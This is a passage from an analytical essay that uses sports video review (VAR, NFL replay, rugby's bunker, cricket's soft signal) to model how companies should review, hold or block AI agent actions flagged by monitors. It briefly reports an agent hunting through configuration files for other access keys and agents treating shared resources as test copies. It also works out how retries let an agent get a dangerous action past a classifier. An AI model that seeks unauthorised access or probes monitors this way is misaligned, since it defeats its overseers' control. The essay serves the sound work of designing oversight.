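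theScore's *Competition committee admits only clear errors will be overturned on PI review* gave the coaches' record at one point as one success in 21. That cannot describe the first 21 challenges, four of which succeeded, but it would fit the poor run that followed. The Ringer reports that Al Riveron, who had by then replaced Blandino as head of officiating, raised the bar after the opening weeks. Mike Tomlin, the Pittsburgh coach, who had helped to write the rule, said that he no longer knew what to do because the standard seemed to be "a moving target".

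The league reviewed 101 plays, including reviews that officials started themselves, and changed 24 calls. According to NBC Sports' *Did the expansion of replay to include pass interference work?* (2020), officials added a penalty in 21 of the 74 cases where none had been called, but withdrew one in only 3 of the 27 cases where one had. Coaches lost all 13 challenges to defensive penalties.

The totals also imply that officials started 20 of the reviews and changed the call in 11 (55%). Officials had instructions to stop the game only when the evidence already looked clear, so their rate was likely to be higher than the coaches' 16%. Even so, the size of the gap suggests that people outside the replay office could not tell how strong the evidence had to be to change a call.

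One coach, Mike Vrabel of the Tennessee Titans, predicted in September that officials would not withdraw pass interference penalties. He never challenged over pass interference that season and won three of his five challenges on other matters, as Boclair reports in *Vrabel Didn't Waste Time With PI Replay Challenges*.

John Elway, a member of the committee behind the rule, defended it by saying it was meant only for blatant errors like the one that cost the Saints. On that view, a low success rate is a sign of restraint. But Mike Pereira, a former head of officiating, named two significant fouls that officials missed and replay did not correct, one of them on the touchdown that decided a playoff game in overtime. The success rate alone does not show whether Elway or Pereira was right, because coaches may have challenged too often. The swing from 19% to 3% to 30%, with no change in the written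 standard, is harder to defend. The league's competition committee declined to support renewing the rule in April 2020, Uproxx (2020) reports.

Austro noticed that the clearest reversals involved plain facts, such as when officials penalised contact that never happened or blamed the wrong player for starting contact. Reviews rarely changed judgements about whether contact was significant.

Instructions for people who review AI agents' actions can combine requirements in the same way. Suppose a company lets reviewers block an action only when it is "clearly unauthorised" and would cause "serious harm". A reviewer who is 60% sure of each, and treats them as independent, is only 36% sure of both and would let the action through. If the harm would be serious enough, a 36% chance is ample reason to block the action.

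### Why costly delay calls for a stricter standard

When a review interrupts something valuable, changing every call that is more likely wrong than right is not the best rule, even though it would leave the fewest errors. The law professor Murat Mungan shows why in *Optimal Real-Time Review Standards* (2025), published in the *Review of Law and Economics*.

The VAR has watched the footage and thinks there is a probability *e* that the referee's call is wrong. If the VAR alerts the referee, the referee changes the call with probability *s*. A wrong decision does harm *C*, and the interruption does harm *K*. Mungan assumes that errors do equal harm in both directions, because whatever one team unjustly gains, the other loses.

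If the VAR stays silent, the expected cost is *eC*. An alert makes a difference only if the referee changes the call. The new call is then wrong with probability 1 − *e*, so the expected cost of error changes from *eC* to (1 − *e*)*C*. The alert is worth its cost when

*s*[*eC* − (1 − *e*)*C*] > *K*

which simplifies to

*s*(2*e* − 1)*C* > *K*

If interruptions cost nothing, the VAR should step in whenever *e* is above 50%. If they cost something, the threshold is higher. With *s* held constant,

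*e* > 1/2 + *K* / (2*sC*)

Mungan lets *s* vary with the strength of the evidence, but the conclusion is the same. If *s* is 95%, the rate at which Premier League referees changed their calls at the screen, and an interruption does a fifth as much harm as a wrong decision, the VAR should step in only when the call is at least 60.5% likely to be wrong. Changing a call that is 55% likely to be wrong would reduce errors on average, but by too little to justify the stoppage.

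The formula also gives a rough idea of what the old 20% rule implied. If 80% of officials agreeing that a call was wrong meant an 80% chance that it was, the rule would be optimal only if a stoppage did 57% as much harm as a wrong goal, penalty or red card. That seems high for a delay of about a minute. Perhaps officials were also counting other harms, such as spectators having to wait for the VAR to finish before they can celebrate a goal. The share of referees who disagree with a call is also only a loose guide to the chance that it is wrong.

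Quicker reviews should have a lower threshold, and football partly follows this principle. Factual reviews in which the referee didn't go to the screen took about a quarter as long as the others, and the VAR makes them without asking whether the error was obvious. IFAB now also lets competitions correct a wrongly awarded corner if the VAR can do so immediately, without delaying the restart. But the corner must still be "clearly" wrong, even though correcting it causes no delay. IFAB evidently also sets a high threshold to keep the referee in charge.

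### When something important follows the possible error

Mungan also considers what should happen when the stakes rise after the original call. One team's shot hits a defender's arm, the referee lets play continue, and the other team runs up the field and scores. If the handball was a foul, leaving the call alone now deprives one team of a penalty and gives the other a goal it should not have. An error would now do more harm, while the interruption would be about as disruptive as before, so the VAR should accept weaker evidence. In the numerical example, doubling *C* lowers the threshold from 60.5% to 55.3%.

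This assumes that interrupting the match does no more harm after a goal than before it, but an interruption may be worse for spectators who have just celebrated. The effect also depends on how closely the later event is tied to the possible error. According to Refsplaining, Premier League VARs are less likely to intervene if the offence took place further from goal or longer before the goal was scored. This is compatible with Mungan's result, because a foul in midfield a minute earlier may have had little to do with the goal.

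Western News (2026) reports that two disputed decisions at the 2026 World Cup revived football's debate over how far back a review should go. Shortly before the tournament, IFAB (2026) had allowed VARs to act on clear offences by the attacking team before a corner or free kick was taken, if those offences directly affected a goal, a penalty or a disciplinary sanction. A later event can therefore make an earlier offence reviewable. However, IFAB did not lower the standard of evidence, as Mungan would recommend.

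### A threshold for flags

Wrongly blocking an agent's command and wrongly allowing one seldom do equal harm. Blocking a harmless command may delay the user by a few minutes, while allowing a harmful one may destroy a week's work. Mungan drops the assumption that both errors are equally harmful when he applies his model to police body cameras, where a reviewer might advise an officer to cancel a stop. If cancelling a justified stop does more damage than allowing an unjustified one, the reviewer should need stronger evidence to intervene. With agents, wrongly allowing a command usually does more damage, so the reviewer should need less evidence to block it.

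The threshold is even lower for AI monitor flags because human review can add information. In Mungan's model, the VAR has already studied the footage, and the referee's second look doesn't help separate right calls from wrong ones. A monitor's flag is only a first screening, and a person who reads the session may find out what the user wanted.

Let *p* be the chance that a flagged action is harmful and *L* the loss if a harmful action goes ahead. A review costs *c*. Reviewers catch a share *r* of harmful actions and wrongly block a share *w* of harmless ones, and each wrong block costs *B*. Assume that the action waits for the reviewer. The company has three options, with these expected costs:

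- let the action through: *pL*
- review it: *c* + *p*(1 − *r*)*L* + (1 − *p*)*wB*
- block it without review: (1 − *p*)*B*

Review is cheaper than letting the action through when

*c* + *p*(1 − *r*)*L* + (1 − *p*)*wB* < *pL*

Subtracting *p*(1 − *r*)*L* from both sides leaves

*c* + (1 − *p*)*wB* < *prL*

and collecting the terms in *p* gives

*p* > (*c* + *wB*) / (*rL* + *wB*)

Blocking without review is cheaper than review when

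(1 − *p*)*B* < *c* + *p*(1 − *r*)*L* + (1 − *p*)*wB*

which rearranges in the same way to

*p* > [(1 − *w*)*B* − *c*] / [(1 − *r*)*L* + (1 − *w*)*B*]

Suppose that in the example deployment a review costs $5 (three minutes at $100 an hour), a wrong block costs $20, and a harmful action costs $1,000. Suppose also that reviewers catch 80% of harmful actions and wrongly block 5% of harmless ones. Review has a lower expected cost than letting the action through when *p*, the probability that the action is harmful, exceeds 6/801, or about 0.75%. Blocking without review has the lowest expected cost when *p* exceeds 14/219, or about 6.4%. All five inputs are assumptions, although the 80% catch rate is close to the share of errors that VAR removed.

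The average flag in the example deployment has a 2% chance of being harmful, so it falls in the range where review is best. The next table shows what each policy would cost for a day's 817 flags, with good reviewers and with reviewers who catch only 13.6% of harmful actions.

| Policy for all 817 flags | Reviewers catch 80% | Reviewers catch 13.6% |
|---|---|---|
| Let everything through | $17,000 | $17,000 |
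| Review everything | about $8,300 | about $19,600 |
| Block everything | $16,000 | $16,000 |

With the weaker reviewers, no value of *p* makes review the best choice. Review is better than letting the action through only when *p* is above 4.4%, but blocking is better than review whenever *p* is above 1.6%. The company would do better without these reviewers, letting through actions with *p* below about 2% and blocking the rest.

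How good reviewers need to be follows from the same costs. Review has its greatest advantage where letting the action through and blocking it cost the same, at *p* = *B*/(*L* + *B*). Review is cheaper than both at that point only if

*r* − *w* > *c*(1/*B* + 1/*L*)

In the example, the right-hand side is 25.5%, so reviewers who wrongly block 5% of harmless actions must catch at least 30.5% of harmful ones. If they catch fewer, the company should improve the reviewers' work or stop paying for it.

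### How the threshold changes with the possible loss

The threshold should depend on the flagged action, because the possible loss varies so much between actions. In the table, *L* is the only input that changes.

| Loss if harmful | Let through | Review | Block without review |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | below 67% | never the cheapest | above 67% |
| $1,000 | below 0.75% | 0.75% to 6.4% | above 6.4% |
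| $50,000 | below 0.015% | 0.015% to 0.14% | above 0.14% |

When $50,000 is at stake, the company should block an action outright if its chance of harm exceeds 0.14%, because reviewers miss a fifth of harmful actions and each miss is so expensive. This threshold assumes that *B*, the cost of a wrong block, is only $20. If blocking a legitimate database migration delayed a product launch, *B* would be far higher, and review would be the better choice over a wider range of probabilities.

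The fast filter in auto mode shows the same trade-off. In the example deployment, only about 0.11% of its flags would mark something harmful, so a typical flag would not be worth three minutes of a person's time unless the average harmful case caused a loss of more than about $6,800.

These calculations use averages, but the company should apply the threshold to each flag. A queue with an average risk of 2% might contain a few flags at 50% and hundreds at 0.1%, and reviewing the 0.1% flags would waste money. To separate them, the monitor's probabilities have to match how often harm occurs. That match is hard to verify at such low rates. Among 1,000 reviewed flags with a true risk of 0.75%, the company would expect only seven or eight harmful actions, and chance could easily make that five or ten.

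Reviewers need a separate standard for blocking an action once they have looked at it. The review is already paid for by then, so they should block the action whenever the remaining chance of harm exceeds *B*/(*L* + *B*), which is about 2% in the example. "Clear and obvious error" would be a poor standard here, because a reviewer who thought an action 40% likely to be harmful would let it through, at an expected cost of $400, when blocking it would cost an expected $12.

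Even good reviewers would therefore often be wrong when they block. At the assumed rates, they would stop about 14 harmful actions and 40 harmless ones a day, so only about a quarter of their blocks would be justified. If a company expected its reviewers to match the 95% rate of Premier League referees, it would push them to block only the most obvious cases. But a company also should not keep reducing the evidence it requires, because *w* rises along with *r*, and users who meet too many wrong blocks may turn the monitor off.

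Mungan's point about later events applies here too. Suppose an agent creates an access key for a test system, and the monitor puts the chance of harm at 0.3%. With $1,000 at stake, the company lets it through. An hour later the agent uses the key to open a customer database, and the possible loss from creating the key rises to $10,000. The threshold for review falls to about 0.075%, so a person should now review the key's creation, even though the original evidence hasn't changed. The monitor therefore has to keep its earlier scores and compare them with the new threshold whenever the stakes rise.

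## Deciding whether to hold the action, let it run or look afterwards

Mungan's model of VAR counts every interruption as a harm. The calculation for flags left that harm out, although it assumed that the agent's action waits until a reviewer has decided. Many football supporters dislike the waiting more than anything else about VAR. Other officiating practices avoid it by letting play continue and correcting it later, or by deciding in the background. Which approach suits an AI agent depends mainly on whether anyone can undo the action.

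### What delay costs in football

According to the Newcastle United Supporters Trust, Premier League staff told supporters in October 2026 that VAR delays averaged 37 seconds that season, 38 in 2025/26 and 28 in 2024/25. These are probably averages per match rather than per check, because the league has published its figures that way. Other figures for 2024/25 are higher. The Premier League (2025) reported 40 seconds per match for the first 25 rounds, down from 65 the season before, and Refsplaining's *Should we set time limits on VAR checks?* gives 39 for the whole season. It is therefore unclear whether delays grew in 2025/26 or hardly changed.

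Delays average only 37 seconds in a match of about 100 minutes, but they are spread unevenly. Refsplaining reports that most matches have none. One match with an eight-minute stoppage and twelve with no delay would also average 37 seconds. Stoppages that long are very rare, but one occurred in March 2025, when officials at Bournemouth's match against Wolves checked two possible handballs and then a tight offside. The BBC's *Why did Bournemouth VAR check take eight minutes?* describes players repeating their warm-up routines. Wolves supporters, whose team benefited from the decision, joined the home fans in chanting "this is embarrassing".

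The number of changed decisions also helps estimate the longer delays. SportsJOE counts 105 VAR overturns in 2025/26. If all of that season's delay had come from those decisions, each would have held up the match for about 2 minutes and 18 seconds. The true average is lower, since checks that confirm the original call can also cause a delay. A company that pauses its agents for review should track the slowest waits, such as the longest 5%, because users will remember those.

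The Newcastle United Supporters Trust's *NUST Annual Survey 2026* (2026), carried out in summer 2026, found that 95% of respondents were dissatisfied with the time VAR decisions take and 67% with their accuracy. It also found that 83% were dissatisfied with VAR's effect on the experience in the stadium and 78% with its effect on the experience on television. The respondents were 1,282 members of one club's trust, about a tenth of its membership.

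A national survey by the Football Supporters' Association drew nearly 8,000 responses, just over half of them from people who attend more than 15 home games a season. The Roscommon Herald's *Matchgoing Premier League fans overwhelmingly against VAR* reports that fewer than 3% agreed that decisions come in a reasonable time. More than 70% disagreed that VAR has improved accuracy, according to the Irish Examiner's *More than 90% of fans think VAR has made football worse*, although studies have found that it has. Supporters who answer such surveys probably feel more strongly than most, but the results suggest that a review system can correct many errors and still lose the support of the people who have to wait for it.

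### The argument over a time limit

The trust asked its WhatsApp group which one change would most improve matches, and the most popular answer among the 152 members who replied was a time limit on reviews. The league's staff said this was a matter for IFAB and that some correct decisions take a long time. A 30-second limit might force officials to abandon a complex check, such as a penalty combined with an offside, that needed 33 seconds.

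Refsplaining describes a harder case, Newcastle's goal against Arsenal in November 2023. Reviewers had to check whether the ball had gone out of play earlier in the move, whether one attacker had fouled a defender, and whether another had been offside. A one-minute limit would have ended the review during the foul check, and a two-minute limit during the offside check. A match can have up to 40 cameras, and nobody knows in advance which angle will settle the question.

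The trust accepts that 30 seconds is too short and suggests something nearer 60. It also questions whether a decision that takes longer than that can be correcting a clear and obvious error. A longer review can do so if most of the time goes on finding the right footage and the error is plain once someone sees it. The objection is stronger when officials have the best angle and are still arguing.

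A reviewer of agents could make the same distinction. Someone still searching a long session for the user's instructions may need more time, but someone who has read them and still can't decide after several minutes probably won't gain much from another minute. At that point the company needs a default. For a serious, irreversible action, the default should usually be to block, since an undecided reviewer must think the chance of harm is well above the 2% at which blocking becomes the better choice in the example deployment.

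### How the NFL shortened its reviews

The average length of an NFL review fell from 2 minutes 20 seconds in the first seven weeks of the 2023 season to 1 minute 25 seconds in the same weeks of 2025, according to TSN's *Why NFL replay reviews are succeeding at unprecedented rates*. Mark Butterworth, the league's head of replay training, said his staff were doing more expedited reviews, in which they decide quickly on a clear error without consulting the referee or showing the referee the video. The average for all of 2024 was already 1 minute 25 seconds, so most of the improvement came before 2025.

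The average can fall even if difficult reviews don't get faster. If half of all reviews now took 30 seconds and the other half still took 2 minutes and 20 seconds, the average would be 1 minute and 25 seconds. Butterworth describes this kind of split, in which staff settle the easy plays at once and call him over for the difficult ones. His figures cover speed, so they don't show whether the quick decisions are as accurate.

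In agent monitoring, a reviewer could similarly clear obvious false alarms alone and consult the user or a senior colleague only on the rest. That would release many agents sooner but would not shorten the wait in the slow cases.

### Four times to decide

Shorter reviews still stop play. The table sets that approach beside three alternatives.

| Timing | Example in sport | What it needs | Equivalent for an agent |
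|---|---|---|---|
| Stop play and decide | VAR review at the screen | A reviewer who is free at once | Hold or block the action before it runs |
| Let play run, then correct | Delayed offside flag | A way to cancel what followed | Let the action run, review it soon and undo it if necessary |
| Decide while play continues | Rugby's foul play bunker | A temporary restriction that limits further harm | Suspend one permission while the agent does other work |
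| Assess after the match | Review panels and disciplinary hearings | Good records, and acceptance that the result stands | Study the logs and improve the monitor |

### Blocking the action while the agent carries on

When Claude Code's auto mode blocks an action, the agent can keep working. Anthropic explains that the agent usually finds a safer approach after a block, so a wrong block requires only one retry. If every wrong block ended the session, long tasks would become impractical. At a false positive rate of 0.4%, a session of 500 harmless actions would have about an 87% chance of at least one wrong block, assuming the errors are independent.

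The user gets involved only after the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. An agent doing only harmless things would need about 5,000 actions to collect twenty blocks, so chance alone would rarely trigger the second limit. A person has good reason to look when an agent reaches either limit. The agent may be working towards something the user does not want, which is the case Anthropic designed the limits for, or the classifier may have misinterpreted the task.

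Retries also give an agent more than one chance to get a dangerous action past the classifier. If an agent made three dangerous attempts and each had an independent 17% chance of getting through, at least one would succeed 43% of the time. The real risk is probably lower, because a classifier that catches one attempt is likely to catch a similar one, and many agents will switch to something harmless. But a company could reasonably call in a person after the first block when the target is a production database. Anthropic warns that auto mode should not replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

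### Letting play run and correcting it afterwards

Football's assistant referees sometimes let play continue before signalling a decision. The Premier League's *VAR explained* (2020) says that, from the 2020/21 season, an assistant who suspects an offside keeps the flag down if a goal looks imminent. The assistant raises it once the attack is over, and the VAR can check the offside if the attack ended in a goal. Waiting usually wastes a few seconds of play, while a wrong early flag ends a scoring chance that video review can't restore.

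The Premier League's *Offside Delaying the flag / Deliberate play / Interference* limits delayed flags to tight offside judgements during a clear chance or a very obvious attack. The assistant referee should raise the flag at once if they are certain of the offside or the ball is going out to the wing.

Letting play continue can lead to injuries, which officials can't reverse afterwards as they can a goal. The Nottingham Forest striker Taiwo Awoniyi was seriously injured against Leicester in a passage of play in which his teammate Anthony Elanga had been offside, according to the BBC's *Did 'late flag' offside law expose Awoniyi to serious injury?*.

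Faster detection makes the choice easier. FIFA explains that the offside system sent clear offsides straight to the officials on the pitch at the 2026 World Cup, whereas in 2022 the information went to the VAR. TNT Sports' *Updated semi-automated offside technology will be introduced at World Cup* (2026) reports that assistants would hear an alert when a player was more than 10 cm offside, rather than the earlier system's 50 cm.

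With agents, an unnecessary pause is usually easier to undo than a harmful action. A command held for four minutes can still run afterwards, but a deleted database may be gone for good. Football lets play run because a wrong stoppage is hard to undo, and the same reasoning favours holding an agent's irreversible actions. The exceptions are cases where the pause itself does lasting damage, such as when an agent is repairing a hospital's booking system during an outage.

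OpenAI lets its internal coding agents' actions run, and a monitor reads the sessions afterwards. The more serious cases go to people within about 30 minutes. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that over five months and tens of millions of sessions, no real conversation triggered the highest alert level and about 1,000 conversations raised moderate-severity alerts, many of them from OpenAI's deliberate tests. That is six or seven moderate alerts a day, few enough for people to read each one promptly, but the example company has more than a hundred times as many flags.

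Half an hour is often soon enough to restore a file or cancel a scheduled job. But an agent that acts every ten seconds will take 180 more actions in that time, and nobody can get customer data back once it has left the company. SecurityBrief New Zealand notes that a faster monitor could eventually check actions before they happen.

### Deciding while play continues

Rugby union lets officials take longer over a decision without stopping the match. According to RugbyPass, officials could take three or four minutes to decide on the field whether foul play deserved a yellow card (ten minutes off the pitch) or a red card. Referees can now pass the harder part of that decision to a foul play review officer away from the field, in a system known as the bunker.

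World Rugby's *Implementation of the 20minute red card replacement in elite rugby* (2025) describes a review that continues after play resumes. If the officials on the field agree that the offence deserves at least a yellow card, the referee may show one and cross both arms overhead to signal a review. The player leaves and the match resumes. The review officer has up to eight minutes to study all the footage and advises the referee to keep the yellow card or upgrade it to a red. After an upgrade, the player cannot return, but the team may send on a replacement 20 minutes after the incident. The officer cannot recommend a permanent red card, which allows no replacement. The referee gives that card on the field for highly dangerous and intentional acts that are clear after a few replays.

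The 20-minute red card is part of a trial that runs until a council review in 2026, according to World Rugby's *Global Law Trial* (2025). A photograph in Doyle's *France v South Africa showed why a captain’s challenge should be considered* (2026) shows that referees were still using bunker reviews late that year.

The bunker works for two reasons. The eight-minute review is shorter than the ten-minute penalty, so the decision should arrive before the player is due back. The officials have also already decided that the player deserves those ten minutes, so if the yellow card stands, the review hasn't kept the player off any longer. In a 2023 match between Scotland and France, the Scotland player Zander Fagerson was off the pitch 64 seconds after the referee responded to the video official's call to check, The 42 reports. His yellow card was later upgraded to red.

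Rugby Australia's *Law variations inspire record scores in Super Rugby Pacific* (2023) reports that the time spent on warnings and cards fell from 1 minute 46 seconds to 53 seconds per match in the first four rounds after the competition introduced off-field reviews. Matches became more than six minutes shorter, but only about a seventh of that reduction came from warnings and cards. The competition had also introduced time limits on kicks, scrums and other restarts. It had told video officials to interrupt only for serious and clear foul play, which may account for some of the reduction in time spent on cards. By 2025 its rules made the off-field review automatic for every yellow card for dangerous play, according to Rugby Australia's *Shape of game refinement a focus*.

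Decisions made with more time can still be overturned. Ireland's Tadhg Beirne received a yellow card for a collision with New Zealand's Beauden Barrett, and the review officer upgraded it to a 20-minute red. The 42 reports that a disciplinary process later struck the red card from Beirne's record. This is a single case, so it cannot show how often the bunker gets decisions wrong.

For an agent, the equivalent of the yellow card is a temporary limit on what it can do. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, an agent hit a login error and began searching configuration files for other access keys. A company could let that agent keep writing code but stop it from using any new key while a reviewer reads the session. This saves time only if the remaining work doesn't depend on the key. The limit also has to be mild because 98% of the example company's flags mark nothing harmful, whereas every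 rugby player whose case goes to the bunker has already committed a penalty offence.

### Assessing decisions after the match

The Premier League says its Key Match Incidents Panel, which examines decisions after matches, found 13 VAR errors in the first 25 rounds of 2024/25, down from 24 at the same stage a season earlier. The panel's verdicts can help officials improve, but they don't change match results. Similarly, rugby's disciplinary hearings can clear a player but cannot undo the 20 minutes the team played with one player fewer.

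In agent monitoring, later assessment is the only way to find harmful actions that the monitor did not flag. The example deployment has about three of these a day among 199,183 unflagged actions. At three minutes per action, reviewers checking a random sample would spend about 3,300 hours for each one they found, so complaints and signs of damage are better places to start. OpenAI compared its monitor's flags with cases that employees had reported separately, and found that the monitor had caught all of them. That is encouraging, although employees can report only what they notice.

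### Why reversibility should decide the timing

Suppose that a person will review a flagged action in any case, and the company only has to decide whether the action waits. Holding it costs *H*. If the action runs and the reviewer later finds it harmful, someone undoes it, but a share *d* of the loss remains. As before, *p* is the chance that the action is harmful, *r* the share of harmful actions that reviewers catch, and *L* the loss if a harmful action stands. Holding prevents the loss *dL* whenever the action is harmful and the reviewer catches it, so it is worthwhile when

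*prdL* > *H*

For the average flag in the example deployment, *p* is 2%, *r* is 80% and *L* is $1,000, so holding the action prevents an expected loss of $16 × *d*. If an hour of an agent's time is worth $30 and a hold lasts four minutes, one to reach a reviewer and three for the review, the hold costs $2. Holding is then worthwhile if *d* is above 1/8, meaning that more than an eighth of the loss would remain after someone undid the action. *d* will usually be well below 1/8 for an edit under version control, but it is close to 1 for an email that sends customer records to a stranger.

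Holding all 817 flagged actions for four minutes each would take about 54 agent-hours a day. If a fifth of them can't be undone, holding only those would take about 11. The table is based on the assumptions that 5% of the loss would remain after undoing one of the others, and that both groups are equally likely to be harmful.

| | Flags per day | Agent-hours lost if held | Cost of holding | Expected loss prevented |
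|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cannot be undone | about 163 | 10.9 | about $330 | about $2,600 |
| Mostly reversible | about 654 | 43.6 | about $1,300 | about $520 |

On these assumptions, the company should hold the first group and let the second run. But if an agent-hour were worth less than $12, as it might be for an agent working overnight with nobody waiting, holding every flagged action would be worthwhile.

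A one-minute wait also requires spare reviewers. If all the flags arrive during an eight-hour working day, five reviewers couldn't quite keep up and would fall further behind as the day went on. A standard queueing formula, which assumes that flags arrive at random and review times vary widely around three minutes, gives an average wait of about two minutes with six reviewers and half a minute with seven. If reviewers checked irreversible actions first, the agents waiting to take those actions would be held up for less time, and reviewers could handle the other flags during quiet periods.

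Reversible actions do not stay reversible forever. A developer can easily withdraw a faulty code change on the day an agent makes it, but perhaps not after other teams have built on it. Rugby limits how far back officials can look. Under the video protocol that World Rugby (2026) introduced in July, a formal review of a forward pass before a try can cover only the last two phases of play or the last attacking passage, and never goes back beyond the last restart, with minor exceptions. No such rule protects a company from old mistakes, so reviewers should see the action before other work depends on it.

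The company should also decide in advance which tools and resources count as reversible, because the agent may be wrong about this. Anthropic lists mistakes of this kind, such as an agent treating a shared resource as a test copy. Some irreversible actions are easy to make reversible. If the system keeps deleted files for a week or delays outgoing emails by ten minutes, a reviewer can restore a file or stop an email after the agent has moved on to its next step.

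## Choosing what the reviewer sees, and the pull of earlier opinions

The company has to decide what to show the reviewer of a flagged action. It could show only the agent's command, or add the user's request, the agent's explanation and the monitor's score and reasons. Some of these are facts and others are opinions. Seeing an opinion or score first can pull the reviewer's own verdict towards it, an effect psychologists call anchoring.

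A football referee at the pitchside screen has already made a call and may want to defend it, but the VAR has recommended changing it. Someone reviewing an AI agent's action is in a similar position, because the agent chose the action and a monitor flagged it. Giving weight to these earlier opinions isn't always a mistake, since whoever formed them may have seen something that the replay doesn't show. It becomes a bias when the reviewer gives an opinion more weight than it deserves as evidence.

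### Cricket's soft signal

Cricket used to make umpires' guesses nearly binding. When the on-field umpires could not tell whether a catch was fair, they referred it to the third umpire, but first they had to give a "soft signal" of out or not out, based on intuition. The third umpire then upheld the signal unless there was conclusive evidence against it, according to The New Daily's *International Cricket Council scraps ‘unnecessary’ soft signal for umpires before WTC final*.

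According to Wisden, the cricket publication, the ICC introduced the signal because third umpires had been rejecting catches when the footage was inconclusive. However, umpires then had to signal on catches they were unsure about, some taken far from where they stood. When England toured Pakistan in 2022, the third umpire spent a long time reviewing the catch that dismissed Saud Shakeel before deciding there was too little evidence to overturn the signal. Pakistan's captain, Babar Azam, said the decision had hurt his team.

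The ICC dropped the soft signal from 1 June 2023. Sourav Ganguly, who chaired its men's cricket committee, called soft signals "unnecessary and at times confusing", because replays of catches may look inconclusive.

The soft signal is weak evidence of anchoring, since a third umpire who followed it may have been applying the rule. Its main fault was that it made on-field umpires guess when they were unsure, then required strong evidence to overturn the guess. An umpire who was 55% sure of a catch gave the same signal as one who was 99% sure, and if the replay was inconclusive, that signal decided the outcome. Umpire's call also protects the first decision, but the umpire making that decision has a close view of the ball.

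A company could repeat this mistake by having its monitor output "block" or "allow" and telling reviewers to uphold that decision unless they find conclusive evidence against it. Reviewers would then have to keep blocking every flagged action they were unsure about, even though 98% of flags in the example deployment mark something harmless. A company should base any decision to block by default on the size of the possible loss. The monitor should also report its confidence, so that reviewers don't mistake a guess for a firm conclusion.

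### Experiments that show or hide the first call

To measure how much an original call sways officials, researchers need them to judge comparable incidents with and without knowing the call. The clearest experiment comes from judo, where two judges had to publicly correct a higher-status referee's score if they disagreed with it. *Judges in judo conform to the referee because of the reactive feedback* (2013) tested 20 certified Flemish judges on two sets of 11 ambiguous video sequences, showing them the referee's score for only one set. When the judges knew the score, they disagreed with it at least 10% less often.

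This shows that the judges conformed, but not that they became less accurate. The sequences were ambiguous, so the referee's score may have been a reasonable guide.

Football researchers usually hide the original call from participants. *Penalty kick or not?*, a study of how people interpret handballs, used clips that ended before the match referee's final decision was visible. This prevents the call from influencing participants, but it also means the study can't measure that influence. *Investigating Video Assistant Referees (VARs)*, a master's thesis by Harwood (2024), came closer to measuring it by imitating a VAR review and varying the contextual information that referees received. The groups did not differ significantly in accuracy or severity, but accuracy was low in all of them, which Harwood attributes to the level of the referees who took part.

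No published football experiment appears to have shown officials the same clips with and without the original call, so how much that call influences a VAR is unknown. Some of the influence is intended. Karanasios, Upreti and Iannacci (2026) report in *VAR was supposed to take the messy human element out of refereeing* that Pierluigi Collina, FIFA's head of referees, says VARs must adjust to the way the referee handles the match. If the referee has been allowing strong contact, the VAR should allow it too.

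The original call can also influence the answers researchers treat as correct. *The impact of video speed on the decision-making process of sports officials* (Spitz, Moors and colleagues, 2018) scored referees against the verdicts of two former international referees, who knew what the match referees had decided. If those decisions swayed the two experts, the scores partly measure agreement with the original call. A company takes the same risk when it asks experts to label past flags and lets them see the monitor's verdict. The experts may agree with it too readily, which would make the monitor look more accurate than it is.

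### Why referees change 95% of calls at the screen

The VAR's recommendation may influence referees more than their own call does. Walker and colleagues counted 250 trips to the screen in the Premier League. Referees changed their call in 233 cases and kept it in 12. In the other five, they had not seen the incident and had no call to change, so the overturn rate is 233 out of 245, or 95.1%. The rate was 97% for penalties, 94% for red cards and 90% for goals, but with only 12 kept calls in total, these differences could be due to chance.

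One explanation is that referees defer to the VAR. In an earlier version of the paper, Walker and colleagues suggested that the protocol may prime referees to change their decisions, and that a challenge by a captain or manager might reduce this bias. In the published version, they say that a high rate of changed decisions may be expected, because VARs send referees to the screen for potential errors. They have no data on what the referees were thinking. The match reports they used also did not record who started each review, so they assume the VAR always did.

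A simple model shows what the figure would require if referees did not defer at all. Let *q* be the share of recommendations that are right, and *a* the probability that a referee who judges alone reaches the right answer. If their errors are independent, the referee changes the call when both are right or both are wrong:

overturn rate = *qa* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *a*)

If *q* and *a* are equal, an overturn rate of 95.1% requires both to be about 97.5%, since 0.975² + 0.025² is about 0.951. If they differ, neither can be below 95.1%.

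Those are high figures for decisions about fouls. In the study by Spitz and colleagues, elite referees watching at normal speed matched the expert verdict on only 61% of tackles. But they saw each tackle once, from one angle, and had to choose between no card, a yellow and a red. A referee at the screen sees several replays and usually has a simpler choice.

The cases are also easier, because VARs select them. The intervention threshold keeps most doubtful cases from reaching the referee's screen. In the thirteen-country study, *Video assistant referees (VAR)*, only about one check in 18 sent the referee to the screen. If the replay shows that a defender never touched the ball, almost any referee would change the call without being told to. The VAR and the referee also watch the same footage, so they will tend to make the same mistakes, which raises agreement even when neither defers to the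 other. The VAR may also show the referee mainly the angles that suggested an error.

Selection and deference can produce the same overturn rate but very different results. This table uses invented inputs and assumes that referees follow the VAR without question in some cases and judge independently in the rest.

| | Strong selection | Heavy deference |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations that are right | 98% | 90% |
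| Referee's accuracy when judging alone | 97% | 90% |
| Cases in which the referee simply follows the VAR | 0% | 73% |
| Overturn rate | 95.1% | 95.1% |
| Correct calls changed to wrong ones, in 245 reviews | fewer than 1 | 18 or 19 |

Referees sometimes reject the VAR's advice. *Accomplishing VAR protocols* (2026) examines 107 recordings that the Turkish Football Federation released from the 2024/25 season, and the referee did so in seven of them. In a related study of the same recordings, İçbay found that the referee and the VAR can interpret identical footage differently. Garretsen, Stoker and colleagues (2024) found in *Who Rules in Times of the Video Assistant Referee?* that Dutch referees were more likely to reject recommendations from less experienced VARs. These findings rule out complete deference, but not the partial deference in the table.

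Nine of the 12 calls that Premier League referees kept concerned the home team. Walker and colleagues suggest that home supporters close to the screen may influence referees, and propose moving the screen into the tunnel. The evidence for such an influence is weak. About 60% of all the reviewed decisions concerned the home team, so one would expect about seven of the 12 to do so even if supporters had no effect, and their statistical model found no significant effect.

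An experiment could distinguish selection from deference. Researchers would show referees clips of both correct and incorrect original calls. For each clip, they would tell a random half that the VAR recommends a change, and the other half that this is a routine second look. If referees defer, those who hear a recommendation will change many more of the correct calls. If selection explains the 95%, both groups will correct the clear errors about equally often and leave the correct calls alone. The researchers could also hide the original call from some referees to measure how much it influences them. Nobody could give false recommendations in a real match, but referees already judge clips for researchers on training days.

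### Slow motion and the order of replays

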